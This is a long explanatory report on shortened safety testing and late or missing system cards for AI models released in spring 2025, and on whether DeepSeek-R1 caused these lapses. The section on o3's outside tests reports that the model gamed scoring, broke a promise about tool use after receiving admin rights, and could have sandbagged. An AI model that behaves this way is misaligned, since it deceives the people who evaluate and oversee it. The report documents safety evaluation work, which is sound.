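# Safety testing and documentation lapses in the AI releases of spring 2025, and whether DeepSeek caused them

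## What are system cards and pre-release tests, and what had the companies promised?

A system card is a document in which the developer of an AI model describes what the model can do, where it fails and how the developer tested it for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic use that name, while Google calls its version a model card. Several leading developers regularly publish one for major new models. But between February and May 2025, developers released some important models after shortened safety testing, or published the card late, with little detail or not at all. The main cases are OpenAI's deep research, o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Grok 3 from Elon Musk's company xAI.

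These releases followed DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. The timing suggests that American companies, under new pressure, rushed out their own models. Judging that explanation requires knowing what normally happens before a release and what the companies had promised to do.

### From the end of training to a release

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the developer saves copies of them, called checkpoints, along the way. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so the checkpoint that testers receive may behave differently from the version that customers use.

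Near the end of this work, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, then looks for ways to make it misbehave (red-teaming). OpenAI described this sequence in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* and said it then adds safeguards such as monitoring.

Besides red-teaming, pre-release tests include dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks, or could operate on its own. Many use a fixed set of questions. Others compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Testers may also fine-tune the model first (train it further on specialised data) to find out what a determined misuser could get from it. A model that scores poorly may score much better after fine-tuning.

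Outsiders do some of the testing. OpenAI listed several in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (7 February 2025): the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, a network of individual experts, and the American and British government AI safety institutes, which had evaluated its o1 models. (The British body was renamed the AI Security Institute that month.) The testing window is the number of days before release that a tester has access to a model or works on it.

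The company then has to decide whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's safety framework in February 2025, staff rated each model's risk in categories such as cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was "medium" or lower, though it could keep developing one rated "high". An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations to the company's leadership, and a committee of the board could delay a launch.

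The card should come out at about the time the model first becomes available to the public. The documentation lag is the number of days between that date and the card's publication. If a company opens a model to paying subscribers on 1 March and publishes the card on 22 March, the lag is 21 days.

### What a good card contains

In early 2025 no widely used standard specified what a system card should contain. Later that year, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one for tests of chemical and biological capabilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their checklist covers the quality of the reporting, so a card could satisfy it and still describe a weak test.

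They want a card to explain which threat a test relates to and what score would raise or settle a concern. It should state the number of questions, the marking method and the number of runs, and compare the model's score with that of human experts or explain why it does not. It should also identify the exact version tested and the safeguards active during the test. The safeguards matter because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens gets a low score whatever it knows, so the result offers no reassurance if a user later finds a way round the refusal.

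McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and to describe any notable disagreement about what the results meant. Both items bear directly on the events of 2025, because a card that included them would let an outsider see whether a launch date had left too little time for safety work.

Without a system card, the public has only the product, the company's marketing and what its press office confirms. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that a Google spokesperson said in April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had undergone testing before its release. That may well have been true, but the public could not check which tests Google had run, on which version, or with what result. A company may have tested a model even if it published no card, and a card published on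 time does not show that the testers had enough time.

Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since a precise account of a biological test could help someone who wants to cause harm. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company give the details to an independent body and include that body's statement in the system card.

### The White House pledge of July 2023

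On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes internal and external security testing of AI systems "before their release". In the full text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies also promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope".

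The companies agreed that each report should include:

- the safety evaluations they had conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as they could responsibly disclose them
- significant limits in performance that affect where the model is fit for use
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment.

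The definition of models "within scope" changed during 2023. In July the commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which meant more powerful than anything yet released. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covered only models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. The September text does not state whether this test replaced the earlier one for the original seven companies.

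If a company releases a model that beats its own previous best but not a rival's, the September wording commits it to publishing a report, but the July wording does not. Neither wording covers a cheaper or faster model that falls short of the company's own best, however many people use it.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out two other omissions soon after the announcement. The companies had not agreed how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release, or whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one that might still change.

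### The G7 code of October 2023

The G7 governments issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI* on 30 October 2023. The code sets no "more powerful than" threshold for the models it covers. AGORA's copy calls for public reporting of capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses, through "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases". These reports should include details of safety evaluations and red-teaming results. A separate action covers testing by the developer and by independent outsiders, particularly before deployment.

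The code is broader but places a weaker obligation on companies, because the G7 governments offered it as "voluntary guidance", as the European Commission's page for the code describes it, and most of its provisions use the word "should". There was no signing ceremony like the one in Washington. A company could just announce its support, as Inflection did in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*.

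In February 2025, the OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a system for companies to report how they apply the code. It named thirteen companies that had pledged to complete the first round, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's copy, applies to general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Unlike the first White House wording, it therefore covers models that only equal the most advanced ones.

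The signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also affirmed that publicly reporting a model's capabilities and limitations was a current best practice.

In paragraph VII, the signatories promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the risk assessments and other measures, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides for itself whether that exception applies. When it does, the company should still share the details with trusted parties such as its home government. In paragraph VIII, the signatories promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company that used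 no outside testers could keep this promise by saying so.

The frameworks that followed gave companies similar leeway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

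### Who had promised what

| Company | White House pledge | G7 code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | On the OECD's list of reporting companies, February 2025 | May 2024 |
| Google | July 2023 | On the same list | May 2024 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | On the same list | May 2024 |
| xAI | Not a signatory | Not on the list | May 2024 |

Anthropic's website also lists the G7 code and the Seoul text among the company's commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists three rounds of White House signatories, the last of which was Apple's in July 2024, and xAI is in none of them. The Seoul commitments are therefore the main standard for judging what xAI did with Grok 3.

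No authority could enforce any of these promises. The White House called its own pledge "only a first step" towards binding obligations, according to the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023). Wang and colleagues note that the pledge had no penalties or monitoring system. They checked the evidence that sixteen companies had themselves published by 31 December 2024, three weeks before DeepSeek-R1 was released, against 30 indicators drawn from the pledge. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. A low score may mean only that a company kept its good practice private, but the figures show that public evidence of compliance was already patchy before DeepSeek-R1's release.

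The three texts also share two gaps. None sets a minimum number of days for testing, so a company that gave its testers three days broke no explicit rule. None clearly defines a "release" either, although companies now open their models in stages, typically to staff, then to selected customers, then to everybody, with labels such as "preview" or "experimental" along the way. In its update of 7 February 2025, for example, OpenAI promised a system card for deep research "before we expand access", although some customers already had the product. That card was already late if "release" means first access, but not if it means wide access.

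### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. OpenAI had released the first commercial model of this type, o1, in September 2024, and by DeepSeek's own measurements R1 performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek charged far less for it and also published the weights, so anyone with suitable computers could download, run and modify the model. It had earlier reported that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. American companies had been planning to spend many billions of dollars on the assumption that scale would keep them ahead, and R1 cast doubt on the size of their lead and the prices they could charge. Investors were alarmed too, and on 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600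 billion in market value. DeepSeek was not on the OECD's list, nor among the White House signatories or the original sixteen at Seoul.

### Four tests for attributing a lapse to DeepSeek

The sections that follow apply four tests to the cases of spring 2025.

If a company's system cards were already late in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek did not start the habit, although it may have made it worse. A lapse that began after that date is weaker evidence of DeepSeek's influence than it seems, because other things changed in the same weeks, including the US administration.

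DeepSeek's R1 competed with the products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI at the same time. If one of these companies kept testing at length and publishing system cards on the day of launch, then pressure from DeepSeek was not enough on its own to cause a lapse, and differences between the companies must be part of the explanation.

Employees, executives and outside testers sometimes explain why a schedule was short, and it also matters whether they named DeepSeek. A complaint about "competition" is poor evidence that DeepSeek was the cause, since the American companies had been racing one another for years. A statement that a company moved up a particular launch because of R1 would be much better evidence, and an internal document from the time saying so would be better still.

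Other causes may also explain the lapse. When Nolan and Kahn reported on Google's missing card in April 2025, they suggested that rivalry among the large technology companies and the political change in the United States might have weakened safety commitments. They did not mention DeepSeek. The loose wording of the promises is another possible cause, because a company that considers its model a preview, or short of the frontier, can omit the card even when it is under no pressure.

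## Did OpenAI cut safety testing of o3 to days?

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times (FT) reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it allowed for safety testing. Its sources were eight unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to assess its models, with fewer resources and less thorough procedures than before. According to Semafor's summary of the story, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the company had previously allowed months.

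The main example was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. Some testers had less than a week to test it, whereas OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the new approach "reckless". The FT also reported that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, which TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) repeats.

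OpenAI disputed this account. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI also said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints it gave testers were nearly identical to the final models.

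Five days after the story appeared, OpenAI released o3 together with a smaller model, o4-mini. It published their system card on the same day, so the documentation lag was zero. The card makes it possible to check four allegations in the FT's story:

- OpenAI gave testers days where it had once given them months.
- The tests had become less thorough.
- OpenAI had not kept a promise to test fine-tuned versions of its newer models.
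- Testers worked on checkpoints and not on the model that customers would use.

The public evidence is strongest on fine-tuning. It also confirms that at least one outside tester worked on earlier checkpoints. The system card shows that one tester had about two weeks, but only the FT's unnamed sources support the claim that others had less than a week. The evidence on how thorough the testing was is mixed.

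### How long the testing lasted

OpenAI (2025) stated in the system card that METR worked on o3 and o4-mini over 15 days. METR published its results on 16 April, the day of the launch, so it must have started by about the beginning of the month and had probably been working for more than a week when the FT's story appeared. "Just days" therefore describes METR's schedule poorly, although 15 days is still far short of several months, and METR labelled the result a "preliminary evaluation". METR had even less time with GPT-4.5 in February, when OpenAI gave it a checkpoint a week before release.

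The card gives no comparable figure for the other outside testers. Apollo Research looked for deceptive behaviour, and a security company called Pattern Labs tested the models' skill at cyberattacks. The American and British government institutes also had early access. The card is consistent with any of them having had less than a week. A tester could also have spent two weeks on an early checkpoint and then only a few days on a later one, in which case the FT's sources and OpenAI would both be right. Neither side gave the dates needed to check this.

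The length of OpenAI's own testing is harder to establish. OpenAI had a version of o3 by 20 December 2024, almost four months before the release. It presented the model's results that day in a broadcast, which the programmer Simon Willison followed in live notes. OpenAI wrote that it ran automated evaluations throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then a final round on the versions it intended to launch. Internal testing may therefore have continued for months, with only the last stage compressed into days. The card does not state when these tests began or how long staff had to interpret the results.

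This also complicates the comparison with GPT-4. The FT's figure of six months covers all of GPT-4's testing, whereas 15 days is how long one outside organisation spent on o3. A fair comparison would use the total testing time for both models, or the time an outside tester had with each. The available figures don't allow either comparison, so they cannot show how large the cut was.

Still, there is little doubt about the direction of the change, because OpenAI itself described a faster schedule. Its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, the day before o3's release, explains that better reasoning methods allowed the company to improve its models with less training than before, and so to release them more often. OpenAI therefore wanted tests that "work well for a faster cadence of model deployment". The FT's sources blamed competition rather than technology, and The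 Decoder's account names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals.

OpenAI broke no explicit rule on duration, since none of its voluntary commitments set a minimum number of days for testing. On the day of o3's release, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, published an essay proposing a "minimum testing period" for the most advanced models. He argued that safety work should not put a careful company behind its competitors.

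### Whether the tests became less thorough

Automation is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism, because it can fit the same number of tests into fewer days. OpenAI tested o3 on more than 100 hacking challenges and ran each one 16 times, for a total of at least 1,600 attempts. It also used 350 questions about problems in virology experiments and 108 about errors in laboratory procedures. A computer can get through such a set quickly once somebody has written the questions and a marking scheme.

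But automation mainly speeds up tests that already exist. It helps less when a tester notices something odd, forms a theory about it and has to design a new experiment. The FT's report about GPT-4 concerns this kind of discovery. If testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, they might have missed them in a few days. However, the accounts of the story do not identify the capabilities, so an outsider cannot judge whether the automated tests of 2025 would have caught them on the first day.

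The revised framework relies mainly on automated tests, which every model it covers must go through before release. OpenAI does slower work, such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and evaluations by independent organisations, when its Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. The company promises independent evaluation of dangerous capabilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

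OpenAI did arrange outside tests of o3, and they produced substantial results. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability. It also found that o3 tried to game the scoring in roughly 1% of attempts. In one of Apollo's tests, o3 promised not to use a particular tool in exchange for administrator rights, then used it anyway. Pattern Labs reported that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

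More time would not have removed every weakness in this work. In its summary of METR's report, OpenAI acknowledged that outsiders can give only limited assurances based on tests run after training has finished. One difficulty is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's answers, but the answers might not have revealed it. Reliable detection would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

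OpenAI gave METR more information for its evaluation of GPT-5 that summer. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning for signs of underperformance, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called that evaluation "a big step forward". In April 2026, a year after o3's launch, OpenAI added a section to the online version of the o3 system card with tests of how well a monitor can detect problems by reading the model's reasoning.

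OpenAI had also narrowed the range of risks it rated. Its February 2025 framework included persuasion, but the revised version dropped that category, and o3's ratings covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would instead deal with political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its products. Several specialists criticised the decision, but one safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to test before release.

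OpenAI therefore tested o3 widely, but its policy on what to test had become narrower in one respect and more reliant on automation. The card doesn't include staff numbers or working hours, so only the FT's sources still support the allegation that testers had fewer resources than before.

### The promise to test fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning a model can bring out dangerous abilities that tests of the ordinary version miss. In December 2023, OpenAI said in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* that it intended to test for "any possible worst-case scenarios" in the risk areas it tracked.

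While the earlier framework was still in force, Adler wrote about this promise in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He said OpenAI was the only company that had committed to testing task-specific versions of its models, which are trained to show how capable the models could become at a dangerous activity such as designing a new biological weapon. He called the policy "truly laudable", but could not tell from the company's published reports whether OpenAI was following it.

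One reader replied that his team had raised the same issue in 2022, when it was starting work on dangerous-capability testing. He had warned that the tests would be "worse than useless" if companies never made fine-tuning an important part of them. Colleagues had agreed that companies would do so eventually and had settled for weaker methods in the meantime, but almost three years later fine-tuned testing was still not the norm.

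The FT took up the same complaint and reported that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. The Decoder pointed to the system card for o3-mini, a smaller model from earlier in 2025. In it, OpenAI reported GPT-4o's performance on a biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such results for its newer models.

The o3 card includes no biological results from a version trained specially for biological tasks, although OpenAI warned in the same document that additional fine-tuning could bring out abilities its tests had not found. The results come from the versions intended for launch and from "helpful-only" versions, which OpenAI trained to answer requests even when they are unsafe. Testing a helpful-only version shows what information the model can provide when it does not refuse, which is a real improvement on testing only the public version. However, training a model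 to answer every question is different from teaching it more biology.

The omission matters because o3 was close to the level that would have required stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help that would enable them to create known biological threats. The Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 had not reached this threshold, but the company wrote that several of its tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices such help.

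The scores show roughly how small the margin was. When OpenAI asked models to correct faulty laboratory procedures, the helpful-only version of o3 with internet access beat the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates (42%) but not their consensus score (54%). In a test of practical laboratory knowledge, o3 beat the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates (63%) but not their consensus score (80%). Fine-tuning might have raised these scores a little, a lot or not at all. In June, Heidecke said he expected some of o3's successors to reach the high level, as Fortune (2025) reported.

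By the time o3 came out, OpenAI had changed the promise. Under the framework of 15 April, testers should try to match what someone misusing the model could really do with the access available, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI kept o3's weights private, so the new text did not require a fine-tuned test. OpenAI's list of changes describes the new passage as adding detail on how the company brings out a model's capabilities. But Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that it had updated the document. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better than the old one, but too vague in places to amount to much of a commitment.

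A sensible argument for the change is that people who use o3 through OpenAI's website cannot retrain it as they please, whereas anybody can retrain a model whose weights are public. The framework also lists letting customers fine-tune an existing model as a change that may require a new assessment. OpenAI applied the rule later in 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss, by training a version of the model for malicious purposes. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI would consider only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days.

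Adler defended the older promise because he thought a company should know the worst its model can do. Under the new rule, OpenAI can release a model without finding this out if it keeps the weights private. This is a serious loss when the model is near a threshold, because ordinary tests may put it on the wrong side, and private weights can still be stolen.

The timing also weakens OpenAI's defence. METR's 15 days of work, and presumably most of the internal testing, took place before the company revised the framework. The complaint concerned a promise OpenAI had made voluntarily, though the company had a fair point when it told the FT that no industry standard required fine-tuning. OpenAI may have run fine-tuned tests of o3 without publishing them, but it told the FT that it documented its methods openly, and the system card contains no such results.

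### Tests on earlier checkpoints

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the FT that it was bad practice to test a checkpoint and then release a later version.

The system card confirms that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini. Outside red-teamers testing for problems with images also used several "near final" checkpoints, and OpenAI combined the results, so readers cannot tell whether one behaved worse than another. But OpenAI also wrote in the card that outside assessors received the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints, and that it gave the American and British institutes early access to these versions. The card does not specify which version produced the published results of Apollo and Pattern Labs.

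OpenAI also reran its automated tests on the launch candidates. This helps guard against a sudden jump in a known ability, but gives less protection against a problem that only METR's slower kind of work would reveal, because METR's published results describe an earlier version.

OpenAI's assurance that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models is hard to verify. Versions of o3 did differ over a longer period. The version OpenAI presented in December 2024 scored between 75.7% and 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, depending on how much computing power it used. After the release, the foundation behind the puzzles tested the public version and found that it performed significantly worse, The Decoder reported.

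That comparison shows that two models called o3 could perform very differently, but it does not refute OpenAI's claim. The two versions were several months apart, whereas METR's checkpoints may have been only weeks old at launch, and a lower score on puzzles does not make a model more dangerous. OpenAI could have supported its claim by publishing the scores of METR's checkpoints and the launch candidates on the same safety tests. The card contains no such comparison, so the public has no evidence for the claim beyond OpenAI's own statement.

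The practice continued after o3. When OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 later in 2025, OpenAI again provided early checkpoints.

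## Why did OpenAI release GPT-4.1 without a system card?

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April 2025, two days before it released o3 with a full one. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, included dozens of test scores and several customers' experiences, but nothing about safety testing. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. AiNews' *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* also reported this explanation.

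At first only software developers could use the model, through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets them build the company's models into their own products. Some had already tried it without knowing what it was. Willison noted that OpenRouter, a service offering models from many companies, had previewed it for two weeks under the codename Quasar.

### How close GPT-4.1 was to the frontier

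A frontier model is usually one of the most capable models of its time. OpenAI's own figures help to check its claim, because its announcement compared GPT-4.1 with several earlier models. GPT-4o was OpenAI's standard general-purpose model, and GPT-4.5 was a large, expensive one released as a "research preview" in February. The other two in the table, o1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
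|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider polyglot, diff format) | 52.9% | 18.2% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 60.4% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.2% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 86.9% |

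GPT-4.1 was much better than GPT-4o, but well behind the reasoning models in mathematics and science. Among the models OpenAI compared, it came first only on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI left out 23 of that test's 500 problems because it could not run them, and counting them as failures would lower GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%. The Decoder pointed out that the comparison did not include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reportedly scored 70% on the test.

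"Not a frontier model" accurately described GPT-4.1's overall ability, but a model can trail its rivals overall and still be strong in an ability that OpenAI treats as a risk. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published seven weeks earlier, singled out performance on SWE-bench Verified when it rated that product a medium risk for autonomy. GPT-4.1 beat both o1 and o3-mini on the same test. A medium rating would not have stopped its release, however.

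### Whether OpenAI's promises covered it

CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the company's policy, cited two texts, including the scope limit in OpenAI's 2023 post on AI governance. That limit uses the July 2023 wording of the White House pledge. GPT-4.1 clearly falls outside that scope, and probably outside the September wording too, since o1 was stronger than GPT-4.1 in most areas.

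The White House pledge is hard to read as covering every significant release, because its limit on scope would then have no effect. The G7 code is a better basis for that reading, since it calls for reports on significant releases, and OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI". But even then, a critic can say at most that OpenAI fell short of a recommendation it had publicly supported.

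OpenAI had also been doing more than the White House pledge required. It published a system card for GPT-4.5 in February, although that model scored below o1 on all five tests in the table. GPT-4.5's unusual size may have been a reason to examine it closely, but OpenAI had published a system card for o3-mini too, which was a small model.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1, it said it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July 2025, because GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many tasks at a much lower price. Developers who switched to GPT-4.1 would replace a model that had a system card with one that did not.

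The spokesperson also cited the revised Preparedness Framework, which covers new deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if existing safeguards reports do not address the risk. OpenAI published the revision on 15 April, the day after it launched GPT-4.1, although CyberScoop describes GPT-4.1 as the first model released after the revision was announced. Staff presumably knew what the new framework would contain, but it was not yet the company's public policy at launch.

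The passage helps OpenAI decide which models need a full assessment, and GPT-4.1 may well not have needed one. But it does not explain why the company published no safety results at all for the model.

### The arguments about the missing card

OpenAI could reasonably argue that GPT-4.1 was unlikely to rate "high" for risk, because its reasoning was weaker than that of deep research, which ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI had already put deep research through its full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and rated it medium in every category. Writing a long report about every minor model may also leave a company less time for the dangerous ones, and o3 was due two days later. No public evidence shows that OpenAI skipped the GPT-4.1 report for this reason.

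But a new model can bring new problems without being more capable. For example, refusal training may work less well in one model than in another. A lower price can also make some kinds of misuse, such as producing fraudulent messages in bulk, worth the money for the first time. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 cost 26% less than GPT-4o for a typical query, and it called GPT-4.1 nano its cheapest and fastest model ever. OpenAI could have addressed both concerns with little effort by publishing a page of test results.

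Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the AI security company SplxAI, objected to the way OpenAI presented the model. He told CyberScoop that he could see the consistency in treating frontier models differently, but OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses, so he expected many businesses to switch. The relevant comparison for these customers was with the model they already used, and GPT-4.1 was a large change from it.

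Adler's criticism that month was about a different promise, to test fine-tuned models. He thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to ignore it, but he wanted the company to be "clearer about having backed off". The same objection applies to GPT-4.1. OpenAI could have announced in advance that it would no longer publish system cards for some new models, but it didn't, so customers could find out only by noticing that a card was missing.

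The price cut and the missing system card can both be explained without DeepSeek. The price cut is consistent with a market in which DeepSeek-R1 had led customers to expect cheaper models, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any competitors. The exemption OpenAI relied on dates from July 2023, eighteen months before R1, though competition may have made the company more willing to use it.

### What outsiders found

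SplxAI ran its own tests of GPT-4.1 in April. Its researchers set up a financial adviser chatbot with the same instructions they had already used with GPT-4o, including 11 security rules against such things as leaking data and producing harmful content. After running more than 1,000 simulated conversations, they concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

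The researchers next added OpenAI's advice on prompting GPT-4.1 to their existing instructions. This did not solve the problem and sometimes raised the error rate. They got better results only when they rewrote the instructions from scratch, which took four to five hours and produced a text of nearly 1,400 words.

OpenAI's announcement suggests an explanation. Early testers had found that GPT-4.1 could be more literal than earlier models, so the company recommended explicit and specific instructions. A literal model may follow a rule as written but fail to infer how the rule was meant to apply in cases it does not mention. Jurinčić made a similar point when he said that it was very hard to spell out everything a chatbot must not do.

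The result has limits. SplxAI sells security testing, and it had written the original instructions for GPT-4o, which gave the older model an advantage. "Three times as likely" is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% would matter much less than one from 10% to 30%. The test also measured how well a business could control its chatbot, which has little to do with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Still, the test was realistic, because many businesses would have switched models and kept their old instructions. A system card comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o could have warned them.

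A team led by the AI safety researcher Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code. According to AiNews, the findings suggested that the model might be less aligned than GPT-4o, meaning less inclined to behave as its developers intend. Most customers never train a model on such code, so this is weak evidence about ordinary use. But OpenAI keeps GPT-4.1's weights private, so the team must have fine-tuned it through the company's own service, and other customers could have done the same.

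### The move to ChatGPT

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-4.1 only through its API, but on 14 May 2025 it added the model to ChatGPT for paying subscribers because, one of its research leads said, "you all wanted it in chatgpt". VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 mini also became the default small model for all users, including those on the free plan. Both models thus reached far more people than the developers OpenAI had built them for.

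On the same day, OpenAI opened a website with safety scores for its models, OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025). This gave the public some official safety results for GPT-4.1, 30 days after its launch. VentureBeat listed the main ones:

- The model avoided unsafe answers in 99% of standard tests with forbidden requests, and in 86% of harder ones.
- It scored 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals.)
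- It scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks, which was worse than o3 and GPT-4o mini.
- When the operator's instructions conflicted with the user's, it scored 0.71 for following the operator's.

The score of 0.23 comes from a severe test. For each forbidden request, OpenAI counted only the 10% of jailbreak techniques that worked best against the model. The test of conflicting instructions is closer to what SplxAI had tested, and its result supports the company's warning that GPT-4.1 would not always follow an operator's rules.

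GPT-4.1 seems to have been no worse than GPT-4o on ordinary refusals. In February, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o scored 0.98 on the standard tests and 0.80 on the harder ones. The comparison is approximate because OpenAI regularly updates these tests.

The hub covered four subjects: forbidden content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. It had no section for dangerous-capability evaluations, so it offered no direct evidence on whether GPT-4.1 could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI described the results as a "snapshot" and advised readers to consider them alongside its system cards, but GPT-4.1 had no system card.

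The argument that GPT-4.1 was a minor release became weaker later in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and OpenAI listed GPT-4.1 among the four models "powering ChatGPT at the time". OpenAI has since published separate system cards for models other than its most powerful, including the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

### The late card for deep research

OpenAI's handling of deep research is harder to defend, even though that product did get a system card. Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web in many steps and writes a report with references. OpenAI released it to Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025 and published the system card 23 days later, on 25 February.

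OpenAI could not say that deep research was not a frontier model, because it ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI did not release as a model in its own right for another ten weeks. Deep research was also the first system that OpenAI rated a medium risk for cybersecurity. Several of its biology results put OpenAI's models "on the cusp" of the "high" threshold, as o3's would in April. A "high" rating that remained after safeguards would have ruled out a release. Pro subscribers had been using deep research for more than three weeks before OpenAI published these findings.

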